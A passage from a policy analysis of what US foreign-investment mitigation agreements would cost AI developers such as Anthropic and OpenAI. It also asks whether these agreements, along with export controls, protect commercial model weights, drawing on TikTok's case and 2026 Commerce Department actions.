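TikTok's spending did not secure an agreement. The company made its last proposal in August 2022, after at least 14 meetings or calls with officials. Officials rejected it because some US data would still go to China and ByteDance would keep some control over the American service. They also doubted that TikTok would comply in good faith and that the government had the resources to check. TikTok carried out parts of the plan anyway, and the joint venture that settled the dispute in 2026 largely follows the same outline, according to Fortune (2026).

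TikTok's costs are a poor guide to what GIC's investment in Anthropic might cost, because GIC doesn't write Anthropic's code or run its servers. They are more relevant to a foreign AI developer that wants to keep serving American customers, or to an American developer whose new foreign owner merges the two companies' engineering teams. CFIUS can also review some minority investments, so a fund that asked an AI developer for a board seat might have to satisfy both CFIUS and DCSA.

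### Would mitigation be cheap?

The totals suggest a simple argument that mitigation would be cheap for AI developers:

- Most of the costs are fixed.
- They don't grow with the company's valuation.
- The light arrangements would be enough.
- The arrangements would protect what matters.

The claim about fixed costs is mostly true of the lighter agreements. A company with 7,000 employees needs the same security committee and about as many outside directors as a company with 100. Staff costs grow, but more slowly than the workforce. The earlier labor estimate was about 13 times higher for a company with 70 times as many employees.

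In the high estimate for a proxy agreement over the whole company, one of the most expensive cases, added staff and separation account for 90% of the yearly cost. Both costs depend on how closely the developer works with its owner. TikTok's costs also rose with its number of users, because their videos had to be hosted and moderated.

Fast revenue growth can make even a high cost seem small. One quarter of the $68.9 million total is about $17 million. Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.73 billion, according to Fortune (2026), so the same cost would have fallen from 0.36% of revenue in the first quarter to 0.1% in the third. If an AI developer's revenue fell by half, the cost would take up a larger share of it, because the developer would still have to pay its directors and compliance staff.

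The formula doesn't include valuation, because a company worth ten times as much doesn't need ten times as many directors. A very high valuation may still raise costs slightly, since directors may expect higher pay and insurance may cost more because shareholders can claim larger losses.

Valuation matters much more for indirect costs. In an invented example, a foreign group owns 60% of a developer worth $100 billion, and the group's shares lose 1% of their value because a proxy agreement takes away its votes. The group loses $600 million, nearly nine times the highest yearly total in the table. If the developer were worth $10 billion, the group would lose $60 million. The claim that costs don't grow with valuation therefore holds only for money the company itself spends.

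A light arrangement would probably be enough for Anthropic, while OpenAI might need an SCA. OpenAI could easily afford one, so misjudging which arrangement it needs would matter much less than misjudging who controls the company.

A heavier agreement could still delay a developer's classified work. If an SCA held up $100 million a year of such work for nine months, the developer would receive $75 million late if the customer waited, or lose it if the customer did not. The developer's profit on that work would be less than $75 million, but the delay could still cost more than the SCA itself. An estimate that includes only invoices therefore understates the cost of mitigation for any company with an urgent contract.

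### Whether the agreements cover model weights

The hardest claim to defend is that the arrangements protect what matters. Most people who worry about foreign influence over AI care most about a developer's model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and the model's design could run the model without the developer.

Mitigation agreements protect classified and export-controlled information. Some also cover sensitive unclassified government information, as at Leonardo DRS, where protecting it is one of the security committee's duties. A developer's ordinary commercial model weights don't clearly fall into any of these categories.

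A model's weights are not classified merely because the model is powerful or the military uses it. A version trained on classified documents would presumably be classified, since it might reveal their contents. The original model would remain an unclassified commercial product, even though it would have nearly all of the capability.

Export controls came closer to covering commercial weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule restricts chips and remote access to computing power, and it removed category 4E091 on November 19, according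 to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Export law can still apply to weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 legal analysis, says that giving a foreign person access to the weights themselves probably counts as releasing technology. But without a special category, sharing commercial weights with an investor in a friendly country might not need a license. Other rules can apply to particular users and uses, such as military intelligence work for certain countries. A model built for a weapon might also come under the separate rules for arms exports.

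The government can also impose controls on a single company by letter. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In response, Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone.

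Two weeks later, the department lifted the requirement on Mythos for a list of trusted organizations and for Anthropic's own foreign staff (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Both models were available again on July 1 (Lawfare, October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

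If Anthropic had been under an SCA in June, the two models would probably have become export-controlled information on the day the letter arrived. Its technology control officer would have had to apply the control plan to them at once. A developer under mitigation should therefore have a procedure for bringing a model under its plan quickly, even if no model has to be covered today.

The letter also treated ordinary use of a model as an export, which is much harder to justify. The Harvard Law Review analysis points out that a user sees the model's answers but never its weights or source code. Export rules have treated cloud computing as a service, and they have not usually counted the possibility of extracting a technology as a release of it. The government's best argument is that a rival could train a similar model on a huge number of the model's answers. Even so, a foreign investor who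 uses a chatbot like any other customer gets much less than one who can copy the weights.

An SCA, SSA or proxy agreement could still protect commercial weights indirectly. A foreign owner has fewer chances to get secrets of any kind when its visits need approval and its emails to the company are monitored. Under a proxy agreement, the owner can't use its votes to replace a chief executive who refuses to hand over the weights.

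A board resolution costs almost nothing, but it also does very little to protect an AI developer's model weights. Its standard terms keep the shareholder away from classified information but don't cover commercial weights. This weakens the argument that mitigation would be cheap. A passive 1% shareholder may have no way to get the weights anyway, but in that case the lack of access protects them and the resolution adds little.

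None of the agreements is designed mainly to stop spies who have no connection with a shareholder. Constantin quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that people seeking jobs "under false identities" have targeted the company and probably will again. An outside director could ask whether the company checks its applicants properly, but the company's own security staff would have to catch the impostors.

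The gap in coverage would be fairly easy to close. DCSA already adds special terms to individual agreements, so it could ask a developer to list its most advanced weights in the technology control plan and deny foreign investors' representatives access to them. A developer that already restricts access to its weights would need only some legal drafting and an extra check by the security committee. The cost would be much higher if DCSA also excluded the developer's foreign engineers, because the company might have to replace people who built the models.
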